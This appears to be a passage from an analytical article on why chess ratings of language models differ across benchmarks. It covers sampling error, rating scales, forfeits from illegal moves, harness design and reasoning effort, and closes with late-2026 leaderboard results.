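#### How can a player that lost every game have a rating of 514?

The small model C1-4B lost all 32 games, and Bhaskar and colleagues gave it a rating of 514, marked with an asterisk. They don't explain the figure. A record of only losses has no finite rating, so 514 is probably a by-product of the software, such as the point at which a numerical search stopped. A player with a true rating of 514 would expect to score 0.002 points in total from these games.

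The record shows only that C1-4B's rating is probably below 1800. Leaving out draws, a player rated 1800 would lose all 32 games about one time in twenty, and a player rated 1500 would do so more than half the time. All the opponents were too strong for the games to measure the rating of a much weaker player.

The same applies to the version of QUEEN without its Leela network, which also received 514. The fair comparison is with the early complete version, rated 1782. Novaknown instead subtracts 514 from 2697 and concludes that removing the engine lowers the rating by 2,183 points. At a rating of 1782, the early complete version would itself have lost all 32 games about 6% of the time, so the games alone don't firmly establish that the version without the network was weaker at that stage, although the puzzle results do.

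### Where could the missing 1,052 points have gone?

#### Sampling error

Gemini's rating from Bhaskar and colleagues would be about 2026 at the bottom of its margin of error, still 877 points above the ChessBench rating of 1149. The margin of error on the ChessBench rating is unknown without the number of games, but it would have to be about 877 points to close the rest of the gap.

#### Scale

The Lichess-scale leaderboard uses data from a survey of players to convert its ratings into rough FIDE equivalents, and 2178 becomes about 2040. If ChessBench used a scale close to FIDE's, the difference in scale would explain only about 140 points of the gap. If its ratings come from a pool of language models with an arbitrary starting value, the difference in scale could explain a gap of almost any size.

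Ratings from such a pool can be very misleading, as Kaggle's were. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Kaggle's April ranking with 1415, yet OpenAI's o3 had an estimated human rating of 1686 there in August 2025. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, which rates both models on one scale, o3 is 844 points behind Gemini, so the two Kaggle figures are evidently on different scales.

o3 itself has 758 in LLM Chess at low effort, 1334 on the Lichess-scale leaderboard, 1686 from Kaggle and 1948 in ChessArena. *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns readers not to compare ratings across pools, even between Chess.com and FIDE, where all the players are people.

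A difference in scale can't explain everything, though, because the tests also rank the models in different orders, and converting from one scale to another wouldn't change the order. ChessBench puts GPT-5.5 only 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90 ahead of GPT-5.4. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, GPT-5.5's best rating at any effort setting is 523, which is more than 1,600 points behind Gemini and 625 behind GPT-5.4 at high effort. GPT-5.5's 90-point lead over GPT-5.4 on ChessBench might be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's 625-point lead on the leaderboard is too large for that.

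#### Forfeits

ChessBench's coherence score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810. Neither share can exceed 1, so at least 81% of its games had no illegal move, and it lost at most 19% of its games because of illegal moves. The 8.5% limit that the critique gives for "the best model" is for GPT-5.4, which had the best coherence but only the fourth-best rating.

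How much those forfeits lower a rating depends on the opponents. Suppose Gemini lost the full 19%. Against equal opponents, this would lower its score from 50% to 40.5% and its rating by about 70 points. Its rating would fall by about 300 points if its opponents were so weak that it would otherwise score 95%.

If the opponents were weaker still, forfeits could account for the whole gap. A player that forfeits 19% of its games and wins all the others is rated about 250 points above its opponents, however well it plays. If ChessBench's opponents were rated around 900, any such player would be rated about 1150.

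This would also explain why the top five models on ChessBench are within 134 points of one another. If forfeits alone set the ratings, however, GPT-5.4 would be first, but it is 120 points behind Gemini. Forfeits probably account for part of the gap, and a list of opponents would show how much.

#### The board or the harness?

*ChessBench* attributes the low ratings to models losing track of the board. Its main evidence is that 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal without a list of legal moves, compared with 73% with one.

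That experiment may reveal more about the harness. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, no version of Claude Opus gets a list of legal moves, yet at least 85% of each version's first attempts are legal, even for one from 2024. On ChessBench, the failure rate is still 27% with the list, although a model only has to copy a move from it. This suggests trouble with the format or the instructions as well as with the board. The critique acknowledges that its evidence doesn't show whether models lack a picture of the board or have difficulty working out legal moves.

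#### Reasoning effort

Effort is the one factor that can demonstrably move a rating by more than 1,000 points. These are results from the Lichess-scale leaderboard:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2037 | 2178 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 623 | 1963 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 457 | 307 | 735 | 1585 |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |

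Gemini 3 Pro gained 1,340 points between medium and high effort, and the cost per game rose from $0.26 to $2.19. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was already strong at medium effort, and its 141-point gain at high effort was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from more effort. If ChessBench ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at a setting below medium, that could explain much of the gap, but the critique doesn't give the setting.

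Even the same effort setting may not produce the same amount of reasoning. At high effort, the ratings from Bhaskar and colleagues and from the Lichess-scale leaderboard differ by 23 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 484 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,087 for Luna. Lichess's blitz and classical scales differ somewhat, but that would affect all three models. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the margins of error on these differences are about ±250 for Sol and ±330 for Luna.

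The difference in cost per game is a clue to the difference in ratings. Sol at high effort often cost Bhaskar and colleagues more than $15 a game, while the leaderboard lists a cost of at least $1.20. The leaderboard figure is a lower bound because some usage data is missing, so the true ratio may be smaller. Bhaskar and colleagues ask the model for a detailed analysis of the position, the best move, the line that should follow, other promising moves and a numerical evaluation, while the leaderboard's prompt requires only a single move. An OpenAI model that adjusts its reasoning to the size of the request would reason much more in response to the longer request, which would raise the cost.

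Results on single positions also suggest that Sol is closer to Gemini than the leaderboard implies. With the longer prompt, Bhaskar and colleagues measured how often a model's first move avoided a mistake, which they define as a drop of at least 10 percentage points in the expected win rate:

| Model (high effort) | 1,000 tactical puzzles | 1,000 positions from human games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 89.0% |
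| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 73.6% |

Forfeits may contribute to Sol's low rating on the leaderboard. Its first attempt at a move is legal 98.7% of the time, so over 40 moves it would need the retry at least once in about 41% of games. Gemini's first attempt is legal 99.7% of the time, so it would need the retry in about 11% of games. Running Sol with both prompts against the same engine under the same retry rule would best separate the two causes, but no one has published such a test.

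The higher figure is the better estimate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's playing strength at high effort. Two tests with different opponents, prompts and scoring methods gave ratings within 23 points of each other, and both have documented anchors. The 1149 may be correct for ChessBench's harness, but readers can't tell from it how well the model would do against a person or a known engine.

### How strong are the best models in late 2026?

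The Lichess-scale leaderboard includes models released as recently as November 2026. These are some of its ratings:

| Model | Effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
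| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No reasoning | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |

The best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have ratings between about 1850 and 2250 on Lichess's classical scale, or very roughly 1650 to 2130 on FIDE's. The range runs from a good club player to a strong one. These ratings apply to models that reason at medium or high effort, see the position and the earlier moves, get no list of legal moves and have one retry. The order within the group is uncertain. Google's models lead, but few of them have played enough games to rank them above GPT-6 Astra with confidence.

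Ratings at the top of the scale may be too low. The strongest anchor opponent, the engine Eubos, has a fixed rating of 2357 and a record of 63 wins, one draw and no losses. A player with that rating would expect such a record only against opponents averaging about 1500. The leaderboard added Eubos to play the leading models. If most of its games were against them, Eubos is stronger than its rating, and losing to it has lowered the models' ratings too much. The leaderboard's developer expects the ratings to overstate how well models would do against people, because people are better than engines at finding and exploiting a model's systematic weaknesses.

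These results are stronger than those from 2025, when many of the models Kolasani and colleagues tested struggled against the random player and no model in ChessArena beat Maia-1100. On March 5, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort won six games against the stronger Maia-1900, all by checkmate and without an illegal move.

Many models still play chess badly when they answer without reasoning. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, the random player is rated 400. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 is rated 103 and Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 7, although the latter rating is based on nine games. About 7% of their first attempts at a move are illegal. Both models are from 2026, but the best player without reasoning is still GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023.
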